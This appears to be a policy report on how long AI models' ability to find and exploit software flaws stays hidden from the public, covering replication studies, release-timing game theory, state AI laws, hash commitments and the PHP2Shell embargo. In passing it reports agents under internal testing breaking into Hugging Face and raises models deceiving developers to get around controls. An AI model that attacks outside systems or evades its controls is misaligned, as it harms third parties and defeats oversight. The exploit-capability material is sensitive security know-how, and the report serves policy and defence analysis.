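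AISLE's better evidence is the record of its own system, which has used a range of models since mid-2025. Fort counts more than 180 flaws that outsiders have confirmed, including all 12 in a single security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Some of the OpenSSL flaws were over 25 years old. He points critics to the public advisories in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. Nobody told the system where the flaws were, but skilled people built it, and the record alone does not show how much they helped. *Code-Augur* (2026) reports that, with a newer scaffold, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro found a flaw in wolfSSL, another encryption library, that Mythos Preview had already found. The run took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39, but the researchers knew beforehand that wolfSSL contained the flaw.

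Epoch AI found a large advance in writing exploits but an unclear one in finding flaws. Serious flaws published by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, and heavier searching with older models might have produced some of the rise. In curl, a data-transfer program that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Chauvin, who co-wrote the review, thinks flaws are often simple to spot for anyone reading the right code. That fits the replications, and it suggests that the ability to find flaws went untested for longer than the ability to exploit them.

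The replications do not show cheaper models writing exploits as Mythos Preview did. AISLE's models described how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, but AISLE did not test any of their ideas. In the Firefox experiment, by contrast, Anthropic gave both of its models the same task, and the older one almost always failed.

### Dating the ability afterwards

Researchers can sometimes find out later what an old model could do. They give the model, as originally released, a newer scaffold and a larger budget, then have it look for flaws that became public only after its training ended, so it cannot have learned about them beforehand. They also need to test it on sound code to count false alarms. If it succeeds, and people with access to the model could have built such a scaffold when it was released, the ability has existed at least since then.

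The closest thing to such a study is AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with the testing company Irregular. Each organisation gave its own hacking tasks to models released before and during November 2025, with much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI also added a tool that condensed a model's earlier work so the model could work for longer. Both the older and newer models improved, but the older ones gained less. Low-budget tests were therefore a reasonable guide to older models but a worse one for models released from November 2025 on, which could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. AISI warns that its samples were too small for precise success rates, and that it could not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, the software around the model.

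AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Its illustration is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. If that trend held, 100 million tokens would give about 35%, and reaching 50% would take roughly 650 million. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because no success rate exceeds 100%. But a test that stopped at 2 million tokens would understate this model's success rate at 50 million by a factor of six, and AISI's runs with the 50-million limit cost only about $10 on average.

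The benefit of a larger budget also differs between models and tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used finished runs to work out what each smaller budget would have shown. On Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, most models gained little after about 50 actions, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was still solving new tasks after 800. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a flat curve describes the particular test, and that the model might still gain from other tools or a different scaffold. A successful rerun can therefore show that the lag began earlier, but a failed one cannot prove that the ability was missing.

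Some of the Mythos replications effectively reran old models. Semgrep tested a version of DeepSeek R1 from May 2025, almost a year before the FreeBSD flaw became public. Given only the function containing the flaw, it recognised the flaw in at least three of eight runs according to Semgrep's tables, although Semgrep's summary counts none. AISLE gave DeepSeek R1 more help and got a correct answer every time. David and Gervais may have stronger evidence. They call one of their models Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier in their methods belongs to a version dated 14 May 2025. If the identifier is correct, a model from that month found the FreeBSD flaw in one of three attempts, starting from whole files. If the name is correct, the result is not evidence of what models could do in 2025.

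Lbath and colleagues sometimes infer that a model has an ability without rerunning the test. They do so only when the model scores, on several independent measures, at least as well as one already shown to have the ability, a suitable scaffold is available for it, and other sources support the match. They keep these inferences, 8 of the 128 entries in their map, separate from the direct evidence.

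None of these studies gave a 2025 model a thousand runs to search a whole operating system, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Such a test would best show when models gained the ability to find flaws without help.

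## Why AI developers delay or hurry their announcements

Once a developer's tests show that its model can find and exploit flaws, the developer decides when to tell the public and, separately, when to let outsiders use the model. Only the announcement ends the lag. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's abilities 42 days after general internal use began, but it still had not released the model to the public four months after that use began. OpenAI disclosed its concerns about Astra 27 days before it began releasing the model. Several of the usual reasons for delay are good reasons to hold back a model but much weaker reasons to keep quiet about what it can do.

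### Reasons to wait

The strongest reason to delay an announcement is that the flaws a model has found may still be unfixed. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the makers of the affected software had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found, and releasing the model publicly would have let attackers look for the rest. But Anthropic was able to describe the model's general ability without revealing the details. Unfixed flaws therefore justify delaying an announcement only if news of the ability alone helps attackers. It might help a little, since they could conclude that a thorough search with the models they already have is worth paying for.

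A developer may also want to secure a model against theft before announcing what it can do. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without the developer's safeguards. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report on companies' internal use of AI models (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), lists foreign governments, terrorist groups and competitors among the possible thieves. They could all learn from an announcement which company to target. Still, OpenAI published its Astra verdict while it was pausing internal work that fell short of its stricter security rules, so a company can make an announcement before it finishes securing a model.

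Lawyers also have reason to be cautious, because a company that has publicly described its model as able to break into well-defended systems will find it harder to argue, after a break-in, that nobody could have foreseen it. Governments can also stop a company from selling a model. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on AI Futures Notes from the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable to delay its release and restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A developer that expects the same treatment has a reason to say little until it is ready to sell.

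Developers have the most reason to keep a model secret when it is useful inside the company. Stix and colleagues argue that an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour is its own researchers, so a model that can do part of their work may earn more by speeding up the next model than by serving customers. Selling it would give rivals the same help, and they could also train their own models on its answers. Rivals would learn what is achievable even from the news that such a model exists.

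AI companies have kept models private for months in the past. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Both cases came before AI agents first found flaws in real software, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that public evidence about internal use is limited. Still, the two cases suggest that six months of private use was normal even when a model had no dangerous skill to hide.

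### Reasons to hurry

Most of the documented announcements also served a commercial purpose. First place in a public ranking was probably the best advertisement XBOW could have had. Google's Big Sleep team claimed a first, which a rival could have prevented by publishing a week earlier. Investors and job applicants want to know who has the strongest model, and they can only consider models they have heard of.

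Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Restricted access like this also makes a model's abilities hard to keep secret, because the developer has to tell its partners what the model does, and any of them could leak it.

A developer also looks more responsible if it warns early that its model is dangerous and describes its precautions than if the model surprises everybody. This may help explain why OpenAI published its Astra verdict overnight. It had concluded 18 days earlier that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and a second surprise would have been damaging. The only evidence for this explanation is the timing.

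### Whether the Mythos announcement was publicity

Critics of the April announcement suspected that Anthropic was advertising, and they had grounds to. Calling a model "too dangerous to release" makes it sound impressive. Anthropic, which sells the model, also chose which results to show and withheld the details of nearly all the flaws. AISLE's tests of small models and the poor result on curl made the achievement look less special.

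In Anthropic's defence, AISI's test and the independent checks of the model's findings support much of what it claimed. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the model may not account for the whole increase. Restricting the model also cost Anthropic sales, at least for a while.

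The announcement could be both good publicity and true. Epoch AI's review supports Anthropic's strongest claim, which is about writing exploits. The charge that the announcement was publicity casts more doubt on the impression that only Mythos Preview could have found the flaws. If publicity did drive the announcement, the lag was short partly because Anthropic had a commercial reason to announce quickly.

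### A game between a lab, a defender and an attacker

Landolt and colleagues model the release decision as a game between an AI company (the "lab"), a defender and an attacker. The lab commits to a release policy first and the other two respond, which makes this a Stackelberg game. The game lasts 48 one-week rounds. The lab can release its new model to everyone at once, give it to the defender now and the attacker W weeks later, or withhold it from both for the whole game. Anyone without the new model uses the previous one.

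The defender and the attacker then race over the same flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it everywhere. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working exploit, or work backwards from a fix the defender has shipped. Each attempt at a step takes a week, and its chance of success depends on the player's AI model. Every week in which the attacker uses an exploit does one unit of damage to the defender, reduced by the share of machines that already have the fix.

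The lab's payoff is U = u − c × ℓ, where u is the defender's payoff, c is the lab's weekly cost of holding the model back, and ℓ is the number of weeks the attacker goes without it. The defender's payoff is negative because it consists of damage and a small cost for the defender's own work.

Nobody can observe the weekly success rates directly, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate them from published test results. For Opus 4.6, the estimates were 0.22 for finding a flaw, 0.14 for building an exploit, 0.24 for writing a fix and 0.29 for testing it. For Mythos Preview, they were 0.31, 0.26, 0.31 and 0.37. A step with success rate κ takes 1/κ weeks on average, so adding up the times for each step shows roughly how the race over one flaw would go. The sums below include one week for shipping and ignore that attackers can work backwards from a fix.

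| Lab's choice | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a fix after | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold from both, so both use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Release to both, so both use Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Give Mythos Preview to the defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

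Releasing the model to both sides doubles the attacker's lead, because the new model improved most at building exploits. Landolt and colleagues find something similar in the full game. When both sides always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changes the defender's result (from −13.79 to −13.22). If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the defender's result improves to −9.47.

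With two flaws, the lab does best by giving the defender a 24-week head start, which improves the defender's result by 3.48 compared with immediate release. Landolt and colleagues set c, the lab's loss per week of delay, at 0.05, so the lab loses 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 by waiting and ends up 2.28 better off.

Holding back is an equilibrium in this game when no other policy would give the lab a higher payoff. A higher weekly cost shortens the best window, and a bigger jump in ability between two models lengthens it. Landolt and colleagues deliberately chose a cost from the range in which a window of intermediate length is best, so the 24-week figure partly reflects their choice. They report that some head start was best at every cost they examined for the Mythos release, and in 80% to 95% of trials when they randomly varied the estimated success rates.

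Withholding the model from everyone is almost certainly a losing strategy, because it delays the lab by the same 48 weeks as the longest possible head start and gives the defender nothing in return.

Landolt and colleagues say their analysis rests on the defender having more tasks than the attacker, which explains why equal access doesn't help the defender. But the benefit of a head start depends more on another assumption, that the attacker has only the old model until the lab releases the new one. The game has only one lab. If a rival released an equally good model in week 8, or thieves copied the weights, the head start would end while the delay continued to hurt the lab. An intelligence agency with its own model would never have to wait.

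The lab in the game also gives the defender's losses as much weight as its own costs. If it gave them a third as much, the 24-week window would be worth 3.48 / 3 = 1.16 to the lab, slightly less than the 1.2 it costs, and the lab would do better with a shorter window or immediate release. Landolt and colleagues accept that a real lab may choose a shorter window than would be best for society.

In the game, a lab gains nothing by staying silent, because the other players know its policy and a defender cannot use a model it has never heard of. The result supports restricting access to a model, but not hiding what it can do.

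### Whether long internal use leaves society uninformed

AI Futures Notes argues against delaying release, at least when the company keeps using the model itself. The post is mainly about AI systems taking power, or helping a small group take it. On that view, the dangerous step is a company using one model to build the next, well before the public sees either. Delaying public release doesn't address that step, and it widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows, which leaves governments and researchers less time to understand the technology and react. The post recommends delaying release only if the company also slows development and internal use, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it.

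Stix and colleagues add that companies may give internal models less thorough testing and weaker safeguards than models they sell. Staff would then learn what a model can do by using it, sometimes only after something goes wrong. If so, long internal use also adds to the lag because the company itself finds out late.

The argument for delay is strongest when the concern is near-term misuse. AI Futures Notes accepts that holding back the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably reduces that risk over weeks or months. It also suggests that the biggest drawback of public release may be faster progress by rivals. But in the longer run it expects gradual release to leave society better prepared, since a long delay followed by a sudden release would expose everyone to a large jump in capability.

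For exploit-finding, these positions conflict less than they seem to. Attackers can use a released model within days, so delaying release by weeks or months has a clear benefit. The remaining disagreement is over whether a description can inform people as well as the model itself. AI Futures Notes argues that limiting access to selected partners loses most of the benefits of public release. A description can also mislead, as Anthropic's March statement about Opus 4.6 did. A detailed announcement with independent tests would have avoided that problem without giving attackers anything to run.

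In July, agents that OpenAI was only testing broke into Hugging Face, so internal use can cause direct harm. AI Futures Notes assumed that it does not, and that making companies liable for harm would therefore not restrain internal use.

### Leaks, staff and outside testers

A leak can make news public before a developer chooses to announce it, but the Mythos Preview leak brought it forward by only 12 days, and nobody can count on a leak.

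Employees know about a model long before the public does. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the text of a state law that forbids AI companies to punish employees for reporting a danger, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The list does not include journalists, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests, so protected reports do not reach defenders. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison, notes that Illinois also protects staff but New York's law has no such provisions.

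Outside testers usually arrive too late to shorten the lag much. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the access periods that companies and testers have published. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the figures warrant some caution. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before release, the longest documented period among recent models. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because proper experiments would have taken too long. Testers who come in just before a release can confirm an ability but will rarely be the first to reveal it, and a company that plans no release has no need to invite them.

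### What the law requires for unreleased models

State lawmakers have begun to require reports on models that companies use but have not released. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must file these reports.

| Rules | Duty covering unreleased models | Who receives the information | Whether the public learns of it |
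|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No, the summaries are confidential |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The same, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | The state's emergency management agency; auditors see unredacted documents | Not the summaries, but the company must publish a redacted audit report |
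| EU code of practice | Testing and risk measures before a model reaches the EU market | EU regulators | Not directly |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None that a court could enforce | An outside auditor and a board committee | Only if the company chooses |

California's lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, as an analysis from the California Legislature shows. According to the final act, publishing such information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a fair concern when an assessment describes open flaws, but the act keeps every assessment confidential, whatever it contains.

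Even officials may learn of a model late, because a company that starts using one just after sending a summary could wait almost three months to send the next. By comparison, the whole Mythos lag lasted 42 days. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows New York's office to pass the summaries to other government bodies, so it could warn an agency that protects computer networks. California's act expressly allows officials to pass on incident reports and staff reports, but does not mention passing on the internal-use summaries.

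The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of the exploit-finding ability this report covers. All three states require a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. Expert-level help counts for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not for hacking. A company whose model makes human hackers far more effective could therefore conclude that it doesn't have to assess that ability as a catastrophic risk.

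The duty to report incidents has similar limits. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but most of the definition depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify unless officials decided that the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that increased catastrophic risk.

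The state laws require a company to publish a report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for a purpose other than mainly developing or evaluating it. Restricted access can therefore trigger the duty if partners use the model in their own work. Anthropic's early-access customers had Mythos Preview at least 12 days before its system card came out. Whether California required an earlier report depends on whether those customers were mainly evaluating the model.

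Illinois goes furthest, because its auditors can see material that the public cannot. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates the governor's signature to 7 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires companies to publish a framework explaining how they secure unreleased weights and manage the risks of internal use. A version of the bill from before final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to unredacted material and has them report on whether the company followed its own rules. Such an audit could establish that a company handled a secret model properly without revealing what the model can do.

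In the EU, companies can follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. AI Futures Notes describes the Act's duties as conditions for offering a model on the EU market, which puts the emphasis on release. The Act's disclosures go directly to regulators, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for testing most of the serious risks, far longer than AISI had to test Opus 4.6.

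The White House accord is the weakest of the five. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed it, and that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Signing was voluntary, and the accord sets no legal penalty for a company that keeps an exploit-finding model secret.

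## How vulnerability embargoes delay the proof

Even a developer that announces an ability within a day, as OpenAI did with Astra, can't show its best evidence right away: a serious, previously unknown flaw in real software. Outsiders need enough detail to reproduce the flaw and check it, but criminals could use the same detail to break in, so the proof has to wait until the software's maker has released a fix.

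When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, readers could examine a few repaired flaws, such as a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, but had to trust Anthropic's account of the 99% that were still unfixed. The repaired flaws probably weren't typical, because a flaw that maintainers can fix within weeks is likely to be a simple one in an actively maintained program. Harder cases therefore tend to become public last.

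Anthropic offered statistics about the rest. Carlini and colleagues report that security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them, and a rating within one level in 98%. They say there would be more than a thousand critical flaws if that rate held for the remaining findings. But the 198 may not represent the rest, because Anthropic, which hired the contractors, sends them its most severe findings first.

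### A hash in place of the report

For some of the hidden flaws, Anthropic published hashes, a technique known as a commitment. In the invented invoicing case, the researcher could do the same in five steps:

1. On 5 March, the researcher writes a full report on the flaw and adds a long random string at the end.
2. The researcher runs the file through a public hash function, such as the SHA-3 function that Anthropic used, and gets a short string.
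3. The researcher publishes the short string and keeps the file private.
4. On 27 May, after the company has released its fix, the researcher publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run the file through the same function. If the result matches the string from March, the researcher had exactly this file in March.

Without the random string, someone who suspected what a short report contained could hash every likely wording and look for a match.

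Swapping the file later is practically impossible. Anthropic's hash for a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, software that runs several isolated systems on one computer, has 56 characters, or 224 bits. Finding a second document with the same hash would take about 2^224 attempts. Preparing two reports with the same hash in advance, then choosing later which to reveal, would take about 2^112 attempts, or more than 100 million years at a billion billion attempts per second.

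A matching hash helps measure the lag, because the model's first success can't be later than the day Anthropic published the hash. This works only if someone other than Anthropic kept a copy of the page, since a company can edit its own website.

The hash does not prove how serious the flaw is or how many flaws there are. Readers know that Mythos Preview could not turn the virtual machine flaw into a working exploit only because Carlini and colleagues said so. A company could also publish fifty hashes and reveal only the ten reports that turned out to be correct, and outsiders would notice only if they had counted the hashes. Hashing one numbered list of every finding would be better, because the list, once revealed, would show how many findings the company had originally included.

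A hash also can't show how much a person helped the model. If a report said the model worked alone when a specialist had steered it for a week, the hash would still match. Outsiders can find out only by running the model themselves.

Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw. For flaws it had reported by 7 April, that meant 20 August at the latest. The 135 days start when Anthropic reports the flaw to the software's maker, which it does only after contractors have checked the finding. A flaw that the model found in March but Anthropic reported on 1 June could therefore stay hidden until 14 October. There seems to be no public list of the documents Anthropic has released so far, and an outsider can't tell whether one is late without knowing when Anthropic reported the flaw.

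### PHP2Shell

The best-documented embargo on a flaw exploited with AI's help ended badly in October 2026. It involved PHP2Shell, the joint name for two flaws in the core of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Each flaw could let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in.

OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026) gives the timelines of Calif and Wiz, the two security companies that found the flaws. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) relays the PHP Foundation's hour-by-hour account of the last two days. The foundation is a non-profit that pays for much of PHP's development. Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, quotes Amazon's cloud business, AWS, on what it saw of the attackers. Times are in UTC.

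| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif joins an OpenAI programme for securing open-source software |
| 1 August | Calif's Ryan Austin finds several possible ways to attack PHP |
| 11 August | Calif reports the first flaw to PHP |
| 15 August | PHP confirms that Calif's demonstration exploit works |
| 19 August | Wiz finds the first flaw, which it reports on 24 August |
| 21 August | Calif reports the second flaw |
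| 17 October | Someone tries an exploit on an AWS decoy server |
| 20 October, 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers start to spread online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces a fix and moves its release forward by a day |
| 20 October, 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its exploit working |
| 21 October, 02:00 | The earliest of several exploits that AWS found that day appears |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, releases the fix early |
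| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix and the details |

The embargo lasted 71 days from Calif's first report. OpenAI attributed its length to the difficulty of the fix, which required major changes to PHP's core, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026).

The attempt on 17 October came four days before the fix, so the time to exploit was minus four days. The attacker used a commercial service that hides its users' addresses. AWS said it did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaw. Somebody inside the embargo may have leaked it, or the attacker may have found it independently, possibly with AI. In Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, the Foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, says there was no reported exploitation before the fix. Her statement is consistent with AWS's account if she meant break-ins at real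 sites, because AWS saw an attempt on a decoy.

Proof that attackers could make an exploit work came on 24 October. Origo's *Milliónyi weboldalt érinthet a veszély* (2026) reports that attackers ran commands 35 times on three decoy servers belonging to the researcher Adel Karimi. He had made the servers easy to attack, so the result does not show that a typical PHP site would have been as easy to exploit.

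### What the finders used

Austin used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly known by then because METR had published a post in June on its time horizon, the length of task it can complete. It is less clear whether an ordinary customer could have done the same work. OKdiario reports Austin as saying that he used no special models and only tools available to anyone. *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, a test by the security company Hacktron, instead credits Daybreak, the OpenAI programme that gives vetted researchers access to its models for security work. Both accounts would be right if ordinary customers had the same model with stricter safeguards.

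Wiz, which Google owns, used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives Argon most of the credit for finding the flaw and checking the fix, though it has an obvious reason to praise its owner's model. Google announced Argon on 30 September, with restricted access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). If Argon found the flaw on 19 August, it had the ability at least 42 days before the public knew the model existed and 63 days before the public could see this proof. But Wiz may have found the flaw with Sol and brought Argon in later.

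OpenAI's researchers identified the first flaw on 11 August, the day Calif reported it. They ran the programme Calif worked in, so their find is weak evidence of independent discovery.

PHP2Shell is better evidence that AI can write exploits than that it can find flaws. PHP's developers had known of the underlying weakness since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix. Austin cautions that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Daniel Card, a consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, says that a person decided where to look. With that help, Calif had a working exploit 15 days after starting. Wiz says that one researcher did in a week what would have taken a large team months.

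OpenAI had linked GPT-5.6 Sol to the Hugging Face attack before PHP2Shell became public, so the embargo didn't hide the model's general ability. But until 21 October, people had no evidence that AI could turn an old, known weakness in some of the world's most widely used software into a working attack. A PHP developer who had dismissed such a weakness in 2024 as impossible to exploit would have wanted to know about this evidence in August.

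### When a rumour is enough

An embargo hides the details of a flaw, on the assumption that outsiders can do little without them. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a warning from Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language. He found that his own AI agents could locate an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", and he could have used it well before the public fix. Simon Willison, a software developer, commented that such fast discovery looks incompatible with the way open-source projects run embargoes.

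This is one expert's experience with one flaw, so it gives no success rate. It fits the replications of Mythos Preview's findings, in which models that easily spotted a flaw in the right function rarely picked it out of the whole file. A rumour likewise narrows the search. If a rumour had ruled out 49 of every 50 OpenBSD files, and the cost had fallen in proportion, Anthropic's search would have cost under $400 instead of under $20,000. A searcher who has heard a rumour also knows there is something to find, so a few failed runs are no reason to stop.

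The PHP leak was a partial test of this. The first posts on 20 October gave the CVE numbers but no technical details, and some gave the wrong severity score. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers then published a notice that described neither the flaws nor the affected versions. AWS dates the first exploit it found on release day to about 02:00, 11 hours after the numbers began to spread. That exploit can't have come from Chainguard's early release, which was nearly six hours later. But Calif's video had been circulating for six hours by 02:00, and at least one attacker had known something since 17 October, so nobody can tell how much the bare rumour contributed.

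Rumours are also hard to prevent when many people need to know. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) lists 11 organisations that worked on the response with Wiz, and suppliers of Linux systems received the fix early too. If each organisation independently had a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22% with 12 organisations (1 − 0.98^12) and about 55% with 40.

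One person who posted the numbers was a self-employed consultant unconnected to any of the organisations. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, he explains that a contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her own contact had told her the same. The news had passed through at least two people without the condition attached. According to the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), private advisories on GitHub, where many projects keep their code, have no field for an embargo or a disclosure date, so maintainers and reporters have to agree on one themselves.

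The maintainers of the Linux kernel have asked people to treat flaws found with AI as already public. The argument for this rule is that anyone else with the same model can find the same flaw, so secrecy mainly keeps users from protecting themselves. Lbath and colleagues similarly argue that the usual 90-day deadline is based on the assumption that discovery is scarce.

PHP2Shell gives the argument some support. Wiz found the first flaw 18 days after Austin's first leads. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of secretly held zero-days in a year. At that rate, the chance of a second find within 18 days would be about 0.3%. But one case can't establish a new rate, and rediscovery was easier here because the weakness had been known for two years. Accounts also differ on what Wiz found. OKdiario describes the same flaws that Calif had reported, while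 Tom's Hardware describes an additional one.

### The case for keeping embargoes

If PHP's maintainers had treated the flaws as public on 11 August, attackers would have had the details for 71 days while no fix existed. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, so publicity alone would not have sped up the fix much, though volunteers might have helped. Nobody has reported an attack from the first 67 days of the embargo.

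Attacks surged after the embargo broke, which shows what it had been holding off. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the 10 hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and later millions. Because Cloudflare had advance notice, its protective rules were in place about nine hours before the announcement. Linux suppliers also had time to prepare updates, as Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports.

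Most of those attempts seem to have failed. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the alarm had been excessive. A test by Hacktron suggests one reason. Hacktron gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a particular website. Two restricted or closely monitored models succeeded, one after about three and a half hours and the other after about six, while three open-weight models failed. The test covered only one site, but it suggests that even the full exploit would not have let every criminal attack every server in August. But Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes serious campaigns from 30 October that installed hidden access and destructive tools.

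In *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, Akamai, which also protects websites, argues that embargoes have worked for 25 years because competitors accept that they will sometimes know things they can't yet say. It blames the PHP episode on people with inside knowledge racing to be first with the news. Akamai benefits from embargoes because it receives early notice that its smaller competitors may not. But it identifies a real weakness, which is that no law binds the participants.

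Chainguard's early release shows how quickly cooperation can break down once participants think the secret has leaked. The Foundation accused it of letting attackers study the repaired program while most users still had no fix. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision, saying he had consulted several researchers and released the fix to everyone, not just customers. An exploit already existed when he released it, which strengthens his case, but anyone who ran PHP from another supplier had to wait another six hours.

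On 23 October, PHP's maintainers disclosed a related weakness that attackers could use only in an unusual set-up. They told users to turn off one optional feature and left the repair for the next regular release, according to PHP's *News Archive* (2026). Users could protect themselves at once, but the advice also revealed to attackers which feature to examine.

Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that the maintainers announced the time of that regular release, on 19 November, in advance and held back the technical details. The release fixed 18 flaws. The security company Depthfirst had used AI to find one of the critical ones, in the code that handles users' sessions during file uploads. The feature in the October advisory belongs to the same part of PHP. Depthfirst may have started from that advisory or found the flaw on its own.

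## Why governments and criminals keep exploit-finding ability secret

Everyone in an embargo expects the maker to eventually fix the flaw and publish it. An intelligence agency or a criminal group that finds a flaw can tell nobody, because a flaw is useful to an attacker only while the target's machines are vulnerable to it, and the maker can start patching them as soon as it learns of the flaw.

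An AI system that finds flaws is a more valuable secret than the individual flaws it finds, because an agency that loses one flaw can use the system to look for another. If the agency's targets learn that it has the system, they may search their own software harder and install updates faster, and rivals may decide that a similar system is worth building. The lag ends only when the system becomes publicly known, and an agency could lose dozens of flaws to ordinary fixes without anyone learning how it had found them.

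*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the US research institute RAND, draws on interviews with people who develop and sell exploits. It describes a grey market in which governments and defence contractors buy exploits, keep them private, and generally demand that the seller supply nobody else. One development team complained that brokers had resold its exploits to several customers, and many developers now prefer to sell directly so that they can control who gets their work.

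### When it pays to use a secret flaw

An attacker may lose a flaw by using it, because the target may notice the attack and work out how it happened, or by waiting, because somebody else may find it first. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice with three main quantities. The stakes are what the attacker would gain by using the flaw now. The attacker knows this year's stakes, but for later years knows only how likely each level is. Persistence (P) is the chance that an unused flaw will still work next year, and stealth (S) is the chance that a flaw used now will still work next year.

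The best policy is to pick a threshold, T, and use the flaw whenever the stakes reach it. The value of the flaw to its holder is then

V = [Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T)] / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

where Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G(T) is the average gain when they do, and w discounts next year's gains (0.9 in the examples). The holder chooses the T that makes V largest.

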